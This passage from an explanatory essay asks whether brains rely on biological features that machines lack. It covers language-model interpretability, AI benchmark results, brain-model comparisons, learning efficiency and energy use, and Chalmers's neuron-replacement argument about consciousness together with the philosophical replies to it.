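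Part of the increase may come from counting differently. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. The essay reports about 90 percent for a newer model, but the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.7 percent. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and the technical paper had not appeared when the essay came out.

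Even if Cammarata is right, 70 percent of GPT-2 XL is about 215,000 units, and researchers still have to explain how they work together. Knowing what each unit does may not be enough to understand what they do as a group.

### What a failure to explain can tell us

A language model contains no undiscovered physical ingredient that affects its answers. Its program consists of arithmetic that anyone with the weights can repeat, but its answers are still mostly unexplained. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point in a footnote, saying that people know how the computer works but don't know what most of the activity in a language model means.

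Our failure to explain human thought is therefore poor evidence for a hidden ingredient. An observation supports a theory only if it's more likely when the theory is true than when it's false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the brain has a hidden ingredient. If it does, they are certain that neuroscientists would still be unable to explain cognition today. If it doesn't, they think that failure would be 95 percent likely, because the brain is so complicated. Their estimate should then rise only from 20 percent to about 21 percent (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95)).

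This argument doesn't show that nothing is hidden. It also doesn't address another kind of evidence, the failure of a simulation of the known parts to predict the system's behavior. The simulated chip behaves like the real one, and a copy of a language model's weights gives the same answers as the original. Running the same test on brains would require more complete measurements, which even the worm models lack.

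### What simple units can now do

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?*, a 2018 Nautilus essay, the neurobiologist Liqun Luo still listed several tasks that people did better than computers, including recognizing a particular pedestrian in a crowded street, moving a cup of tea smoothly to one's lips, and "conceptualization and creativity".

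Some of these claims did not last. Quanta Magazine reported in April 2025 that artificial networks could predict the structure of almost any known protein with high accuracy and write a short story about McDonald's in the style of Jane Austen. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own. The problems are very hard, but they are written for school pupils, and their setters already know the solutions.

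Another early landmark was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to test whether a program can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent, but it had trained on public puzzles of the same kind, and this score took about 172 times as much computation as a run that scored 75.7 percent.

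The networks behind these results have no dendrites, glial cells, electric fields between units or metabolism. So playing chess, writing a passable story and solving Olympiad problems don't require any of these.

Machines with fully known parts don't show that brains work without the features those machines lack, just as aeroplanes don't show that birds fly without feathers. They also don't show that simple units can do everything a person can. Moving a cup smoothly through a cluttered kitchen is a different kind of achievement from solving a geometry problem, and success at one is weak evidence about the other.

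Some claims are hard to test because they mix what a machine can do with how it does it. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who wants to add biological detail to artificial networks, told Quanta Magazine that these networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain does. The Olympiad results count strongly against him if reasoning means reaching correct conclusions through several steps on unfamiliar problems. But he may mean that the networks don't reach those conclusions the way people do, which no test score could settle. The historian Matthew Cobb similarly told the magazine that a maggot knows things about the world in a way that no computer does. To make that claim testable, he would have to say what this knowledge lets the maggot do.

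Theorem-proving systems don't refute Penrose's claim about mathematical understanding either. He argues from Gödel's theorem that no single program could capture everything mathematicians can establish, and one program could prove many theorems without contradicting this. He never denied that computers can prove theorems, including ones that people find difficult. He could also say that the systems depend on human insight, since they learn from human mathematics.

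But machine proofs make his proposed ingredient less useful as an explanation. If a program can do the mathematics that people actually do, we don't need non-computable physics to explain how people do it. It would be needed only to explain some further insight, and its supporters would have to identify a theorem that depends on that insight.

### Similar answers from different mechanisms

A defender of biology can accept all this and reply that machines get similar results in a different way. In chess, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster considers a few promising moves in depth. Both methods produce strong moves, but Deep Blue is a bad model of how a grandmaster's brain works.

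The Transmitter describes several differences between language models and brains that have nothing to do with the detail of single neurons. Most language models are transformers, which process a text in separate steps and have no activity of their own that continues between steps. A transformer keeps track of what came before by reading an ever longer text, whereas a brain holds recent events partly in its continuing activity. ChatGPT can't obey a request to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it can use another program as a clock.

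Some researchers nevertheless find that language models and brains represent sentences in similar ways. They typically record people's brain activity while the people read or listen, give the same sentences to a model, and fit an equation for each small region of the brain:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Each a is the activity of one unit in the model, and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit some of the recordings. Then they test the equation on sentences they held back. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not predict them exactly. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.24 with the recordings, and the highest correlation the noise allows is 0.32, the model scores 75 percent.

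In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Ev Fedorenko of MIT and colleagues reported that the best models came close to 100 percent on some recordings. In 2024 Eghbal Hosseini, Fedorenko and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on different amounts of text. A version trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear in ten years, predicted brain responses nearly as well as any.

Other researchers doubt that such scores mean much. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in 2024. In some earlier studies, researchers had chosen test sentences at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used to fit the equation. Brain signals drift slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings whatever they mean. The team found that a simple measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

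The same team then kept whole passages apart. Untrained models, which have had no exposure to language, had scored surprisingly well in earlier work, but they now predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position could explain. Those two measures, plus simple representations of word meanings, accounted for most of a trained model's success. Only a small part depended on how the model combines words in context, which is the source of its abilities.

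Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used stricter tests to follow models through their training. The match with the brain's language areas improved as the models learned grammar, and was less closely related to their growth in world knowledge and reasoning. Once the models became more proficient than people, better next-word prediction no longer came with a better match. Larger models did not reliably match the brain better after the researchers controlled for the number of units. These results suggest that the resemblance is real but limited to certain aspects of language.

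Even a perfect score would be weak evidence on whether brains contain something machines lack. A typical brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and several seconds, so it can't reveal whether a dendrite or a molecule did some of the processing. Thomas Naselaris of the University of Minnesota, who studies vision, told Quanta Magazine that comparing the two systems is like "the myopic leading the myopic", because researchers have trouble seeing inside either.

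### Learning from less

The best argument for defenders of biology is that children learn language from far less data than machines do. By the age of 13, a child has typically heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 language model, on more than 15 trillion word fragments. At about three-quarters of a word each, that is over 100,000 times as many words as the child heard.

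Comparing word counts somewhat overstates how much more efficiently a 13-year-old learns than Llama 3. The model learned several languages, programming and a great deal of law and medicine, and no 13-year-old knows all of that. The child also had years of sight, touch and conversation, which the word count leaves out. Still, few researchers think these differences explain the whole gap. Low-level biology might explain the rest, but so might better training methods, innate structure or different goals for learning.

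Better training methods clearly explain some of it. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words. In the first year, the winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words on the organizers' tests, which include tests of grammar. The organizers reported that in the second year, models did better when trained with more computation on the same limited text. Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) also got the same accuracy from about a fifth of the data. They did this by discouraging large weights much more strongly than usual, going over the text repeatedly and combining the predictions of several large networks. All these models used ordinary artificial units.

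A factor of five is far less than 100,000, but it shows that developers had not been making full use of their data, perhaps because for years it was cheaper to collect more text than to learn more from each sentence.

Children also don't start from nothing, because evolution has shaped the brain that does the learning. But the genome is too small to list all the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. The brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and specifying the target neuron of each synapse would take about 36 bits. The full list would need some 600,000 times more information than the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador infers from this limit that genes supply rules for wiring rather than a complete diagram. Such rules could still make a brain quick to learn the things that mattered to its ancestors.

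Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths (2025) gave an artificial network a head start of this kind. They trained it on many small invented languages, adjusting only its starting weights so that it could learn the next language quickly. It then learned new patterns from a few examples, whereas a standard network needed far more. The training on invented languages took a lot of data, but so did evolution, and it is debatable whether either should count toward the data a learner needs.

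The brain may also have better learning goals than a language model, which mostly learns to predict text, with later training that rewards useful answers. In 2016 Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording suggested that different parts of the brain optimize different things, and that these goals change as a child develops. For instance, an infant might be born with a crude tendency to look at faces, which would supply the examples it needs to learn who people are. A program could use the same goals. There is still little evidence that they explain why children learn so efficiently.

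Low-level biology could contribute too. A single plateau potential in a mouse's dendrites can make a cell respond to a new place, much faster than ordinary training changes a network. But networks of simple units can also learn from one example. After "Zorvik Plim" has appeared once in a text, an induction head can help predict "Plim" the next time "Zorvik" appears. This learning is lost when the text is removed, whereas the mouse's synapses can stay changed. So biology may have an advantage in retaining what it learns from a single experience, though software can store one as well.

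Comparing dendritic networks with simple ones could help settle this, as long as the simple ones also had the best training and starting weights. So far, the changes known to help most have not altered the unit itself.

### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that no artificial network could ever do so. Over 20 years, that comes to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Researchers have estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 370 times as much. But every copy of the model shares the same training, while each person has to learn from the beginning. If a million people use the model, its training energy comes to 1.3 kilowatt-hours per user. Leo Kozachkov, whose astrocyte model was discussed earlier, told the magazine that researchers disagree about what to compare, including whether to count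 the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain.

A machine can even use less energy than a brain for a single task. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so the brain of a person who spent ten minutes writing a similar reply would use 14 times as much. Google's self-reported figure excludes training, and a long piece of reasoning can use far more energy. The brain's energy use also covers other functions, such as controlling posture and breathing.

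Where the brain is more efficient than a machine, its layout seems to be much of the reason. Luo explains in Nautilus that a neuron performs at most about a thousand basic operations a second, some 10 million times fewer than a personal computer, and that its signals are accurate to only about one part in a hundred. The brain makes up for this by using huge numbers of neurons at once and averaging out much of their noise.

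Keeping memory and calculation together, as synapses do, also saves energy, and engineers can do this without imitating a cell. In 2023 IBM described NorthPole, a chip that keeps its memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. On a standard image-recognition test, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor made with comparable technology.

Some of the brain's energy efficiency probably depends on its chemistry and on the small voltages its cells use. A robot that carries its own battery might have good reason to imitate these features, but a machine connected to the mains can use more energy instead.

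## Whether a functional copy of a brain could lack anything

A machine that copied a person's brain well enough would complain of headaches and describe sunsets just as that person does. Functionalists think it would also have the person's experiences, while biological naturalists think it might have none. The machine's behaviour can't settle this, because both sides expect the same behaviour.

Some philosophers have tried to get around this by imagining a conscious person being turned into the machine in tiny steps. Zenon Pylyshyn described the idea in 1980. Cuda (1985) used a version against Searle, with tiny people who can each read and change the state of a neuron. The version most discussed today is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts.

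### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers describes a system's functional organization by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the system's inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. He claims that, as a law of nature, any two systems with the same organization, in corresponding states, have the same experiences. An unconscious copy might be conceivable, but he thinks none could exist in our world.

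He defends the claim by supposing that it is false. In that case, a silicon copy of a person, called Robot, could have the same organization but no experience. A surgeon could turn the person into Robot gradually, starting by replacing one neuron with a chip. Converters would turn incoming voltages and chemicals into digital signals, and turn the chip's output back into voltages and chemicals. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeon needs converters only at the edge of the silicon region. If glial cells matter, the surgeon replaces them too. At the end the brain has no living cells, yet behaviour has stayed the same throughout.

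Since the person is conscious and Robot isn't, experience must disappear at some point during the replacement. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron removes a whole field of vivid experience, and the surgeon could turn that experience off and on by swapping the neuron out and back in. Chalmers finds this very implausible. No known fundamental law contains such a jump, and any place for it would be arbitrary.

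If experience fades gradually, someone in the middle of the series must have much weaker experience than at the start. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a basketball game. The players' bright red uniforms look pale pink to Joe, and the roar of the crowd sounds like a distant rumble. But Joe still says that the uniforms are bright and the crowd is loud, because his organization hasn't changed. If beliefs depend on that organization, he also believes what he says, so he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing even though he is rational and attentive.

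Chalmers rejects this possibility because he thinks a rational, attentive person would notice such a large change in experience. The argument depends on this premise. If it is true, neither Joe's experience nor Robot's has faded.

This doesn't rule out that Robot has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. For that, Chalmers uses a second thought experiment, in which the surgeon replaces the brain a tenth at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one of these steps must change the experience noticeably. The surgeon installs the silicon version of that tenth beside the living one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch repeatedly makes the person's experience "dance" between two colours. But the person doesn't look surprised or mention a change, because the two circuits do the same job.

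Chalmers adds that if experience depended on the material as well as the organization, our own qualia might be changing now without our noticing, since the molecules in our cells change constantly. He admits that the argument doesn't rule out changes that are too small to notice or outside the person's attention. His thought experiment also can't swap circuits that run at very different speeds, though he could slow one system to match the other.

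### Whether the person would notice

Noticing is a brain process that involves directing attention, making a judgement, remembering it and perhaps speaking. The thought experiment keeps all of this the same, so the person would not report a change whatever happened to the experience. If someone carried out the operation, both sides would predict the same report, and hearing it should not change anyone's mind. Chalmers agrees that doing the experiment would be pointless because we already know what the subject would say, although he thinks the subject would become more convinced of his view.

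His argument relies instead on how strange it would be for Joe to be so wrong. This is a weaker consideration than it first appears, because our reasons for trusting people's judgements about their experience come from ordinary brains. When experience fades in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, the brain's functioning changes too. Nobody has observed a case in which the brain's material changes and its functioning stays the same, so we don't know whether such judgements would still be reliable then.

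Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, applies this to the dancing colours. He thinks it is not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real change if the front of the brain received exactly the same signals from the back. In *AI and Consciousness*, he also argues that neural replacement may be the kind of situation in which we should expect introspection to fail.

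Chalmers says that people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, are no longer fully rational, whereas Joe's mental processes work as well as anyone's. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) reports Block's reply that something is wrong with Joe, since the processes he uses to examine his experience give false results. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his organization is normal, but the dispute is about whether normal organization is enough.

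Searle suggested that you might notice your experience disappearing as chips replaced your neurons. You might want to cry out that you were going blind, but hear your own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers persuasively replies that the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and Searle doesn't think the chips have thoughts, so nothing in the head could produce the panic. Someone who thinks experience disappears should therefore accept that you wouldn't notice.

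Mogensen offers a way to avoid both fading and sudden disappearance. Suppose consciousness is a certain pattern of brain activity across many regions. If someone gradually replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, at some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. Similarly, it might become unclear whether Joe's mixture of neurons and chips still counts as a brain. It would then be unclear whether he had his original vivid experience, but he would never have a faint one, so he would not be a conscious person who is wrong about what he experiences.

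This answer is difficult to apply if the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first. One would then expect Joe to lose his sight without noticing but keep his hearing. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of an experience exist only as parts of the whole, so the remaining neurons can't produce hearing on their own. Defenders of his reply therefore have to accept both that consciousness can have borderline cases and that it is unified in this way.

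Sebastián and Martínez defend sudden disappearance instead. Mogensen describes their example, in which the vividness of experience, H, changes according to:

dH/dt = L·H + H³ − H⁵

In the equation, L stands for the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values, and H stands for the level of experience. If experience starts out vivid and L is −0.24, H settles at about 0.77. If L drops to −0.26, H falls to zero, so under this equation a tiny change in the brain can end experience. But Mogensen points out that nobody has given a reason to think experience follows this equation, and that H still passes through the values in between as it falls.

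These replies show that biological naturalists can reject Chalmers's argument if they accept that a person's experience could change greatly without affecting any of their thoughts about it, but none shows that Robot would lack experience. Biological naturalists then need a reason to trust ordinary people's reports of their experience, since the evidence for biological naturalism depends on those reports. They can answer that ordinary brains are all made of the same material.

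### A gas that passes through the cell

The surgeon's first step also raises the question of whether a chip could do everything a neuron does. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that evolution has combined the brain's metabolism and information processing so closely that few other materials could do the same job. Seth and Godfrey-Smith make similar arguments.

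When calcium enters a neuron through NMDA receptors, for example, a nearby enzyme can produce nitric oxide. This gas passes through the membrane into neighbouring cells, where it switches on another enzyme and starts reactions that can change the strength of synapses. It also widens blood vessels.

If a small source releases the gas steadily, its concentration at distance r is proportional to:

e^(−r/λ) / r, where λ = √(D/k)

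D measures how fast the gas spreads, about 3,000 square micrometres per second, and k measures how fast it breaks down. Estimates of its lifetime in the brain vary widely. If half of it disappears every 10 milliseconds, k is about 69 per second and λ is about 6.6 micrometres. A sphere of that radius in the cortex contains roughly 1,200 synapses, most of which belong to other neurons.

A chip that copied only the neuron's spikes would deprive those synapses of nitric oxide. The surgeon could add a source of the gas, but it would have to release the gas in the right places. The chip would also need sensors wherever the original cell responds to the gas, so it would need something like the cell's branches. And it would have to keep track of changes inside the cell, which Cao counts as part of what a neuron does because they affect how it responds later. Each effect the chip reproduces makes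 it more like a neuron, and *AI and Consciousness* concludes that a perfect replacement would probably have to be another biological neuron.

However, the gas becomes less necessary as chips replace more of the brain. Two neighbouring chips can instead exchange a number that represents its concentration. Once the whole brain is silicon, there are no living synapses for the gas to affect and no tissue that needs blood. The difficulty of building a chip that fits among living cells therefore doesn't show that an all-silicon copy is impossible.

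The complete copy would still need to calculate the gas's effects. Suppose a program divides a brain of 1.2 litres into blocks 10 micrometres wide and uses ten operations to update each block. A simple method would have to update every block about 180 times a second, for a total of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Blocks 1 micrometre wide would be 1,000 times as numerous and need updating 100 times as often, raising the total to about 2 × 10²⁰. The larger blocks are wider than λ, so they would be too coarse to show exactly which synapses receive the gas. Nobody knows whether the brain depends on that detail.

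Cao warns that some simulations could require so much computation that they would be physically impossible in the time and space available, even if a computer could complete them in theory. Her example is simulating how two proteins interact, which takes an enormous amount of computation for less than a millisecond of activity. This is a serious objection to copying every molecule, but a chip may not need to do that.

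Chalmers's principle applies only to systems that have a brain's organization, as he and Cao both recognize. If no silicon device could have that organization, the principle could still be true, but it would have no bearing on whether a silicon machine could be conscious.

### What counts as a good enough copy

Functionalists answer that a copy needs to include only the effects that matter to cognition. In a later book, Chalmers argued that an approximate copy is good enough because neurons are noisy. If the same input can make a neuron fire anywhere from 8 to 12 times, a chip that fires 9 times is within the neuron's normal range.

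Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, replies that neurons also change as they work, so small differences between a neuron and its replacement add up. He doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material makes sense. Even an extra millisecond of delay changes what the system does, and he thinks it slightly changes experience too. Experience could change "first a little, then a lot" as the surgeon replaces more neurons.

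Small differences in timing alone can't remove experience, though, because ordinary brains have them all the time. In Hodgkin and Huxley's model, the gates of a nerve fibre work three times as fast when the temperature rises by 10°C. At that rate, a fever of 39°C would speed them up by about 25 percent, yet people with such a fever are conscious. If the differences grew until the machine behaved unlike a person, it would no longer be a good copy. If it still behaved normally, Godfrey-Smith would need another reason to think its experience had changed a lot.

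By the functionalist's standard, an engineer can test whether an effect matters to cognition by leaving it out and checking whether the machine loses an ability. Using the same test for consciousness assumes that experience depends only on things that affect ability, which biological naturalists deny. Chalmers offers the replacement argument as a reason to accept this assumption, but that argument depends on the premise that people would notice a large change in their experience.

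Godfrey-Smith's objection doesn't settle the matter in favor of biological naturalists either. He accepts that it only removes a reason for thinking the material is irrelevant, and doesn't show that biological details matter.

*AI and Consciousness* gives a different reason to doubt that consciousness requires every detail of our cells. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so it would be surprising if Earth had the only conscious beings. Beings that evolved elsewhere probably don't have neurons exactly like ours. If some of them are conscious, consciousness can't require all the details of human cells. This argument depends on guesses about life that nobody has found, and Schwitzgebel accepts that conscious beings everywhere might share some feature that silicon chips lack.

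### A simulated storm and a simulated calculator

A program that calculates everything that matters in a brain might still only represent a mind, in the way that a simulated storm represents a storm without making anyone wet. But when someone enters 3 + 4 into a simulated pocket calculator and it displays 7, the program has really added the numbers.

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* makes the distinction more precise. A simulation shares a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate also shares the relevant physical properties and processes. For example, a simple model of a forest fire is a grid of numbers in which 0 is empty ground, 1 is a tree and 2 is a burning tree. At each step, every 2 becomes a 0, and every 1 next to a 2 becomes a 2. If a row starts as 1, 2, 1, 1, it becomes 2, 0, 2, 1. The 2s spread as a fire might, but nothing gets hot. An artificial heart,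 however, pumps blood, so it is a duplicate in the respect that matters, even though it isn't made of heart muscle.

Whether something is a duplicate depends on which properties are relevant. An electronic chip might duplicate a neuron under a model that includes only voltages and connection strengths, but not under one that includes nitric oxide. To know whether a machine duplicates the basis of consciousness, we would first need the right model of that basis.

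A simulation can have real effects when connected to the world. A simulated thermostat wired to a heater can control the temperature of a real room. Similarly, a simulated brain connected to a robot could hold a real conversation or carry a real cup. A simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness requires water, but the simulated thermostat does control the room, because control consists of responding to the temperature in the right way.

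If consciousness consists of using information in a certain way, it is like addition, which a computer really performs, and the right program would be conscious. If it consists of a physical process, such as an electric field or certain chemical reactions, it is like a storm, which a program can only describe. Cao warns against reaching the first conclusion too quickly. A chess move is the same move whether a machine shows it on a screen or speaks it aloud, but this doesn't show that the process that produced the move could also take different forms.

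An experiment that changed the brain's material while keeping its computation the same couldn't show whether consciousness is like the storm or the calculator, because the person's reports would stay the same too. Researchers could instead compare how well each kind of theory explains experience in ordinary people, whose reports both sides mostly trust. If a theory based on chemistry or fields correctly predicted which brain processes are conscious and what they feel like, including cases that no computational theory could predict, that would be good evidence that consciousness is like the storm. If a computational theory predicted all this and the physical details added nothing, the calculator would be the better comparison. No theory of either kind has come close to this, and someone could still doubt that a theory tested on people applies to machines.

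### What a copy needs for cognition

Since cognition is defined by what a system can do, a copy that performs as well as the original brain lacks nothing cognitive, even if it is only a simulation. For example, if it works out a proof or plans a journey, it has produced a real proof or plan.

A functional copy of a brain has to match the original over time as well as in a short conversation. A copy that left out nitric oxide might answer every question correctly today but learn differently over the next year. It would then lack an ability, and engineers would have to restore nitric oxide's effect or produce the same learning another way.

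A machine can match human abilities without giving the same answers as a particular person. Two people can be equally good at chess and choose different moves. A copy meant to continue one person's habits and memories would need much more detail from that person's brain than such a machine would.

Cao mainly doubts that a machine could copy the whole collection of processes that make up a mind in everyday life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about machines matching specific abilities under restricted conditions, where far fewer of the brain's properties matter. Even if only living neurons can do everything that neurons do, a machine could have the same abilities by working differently.
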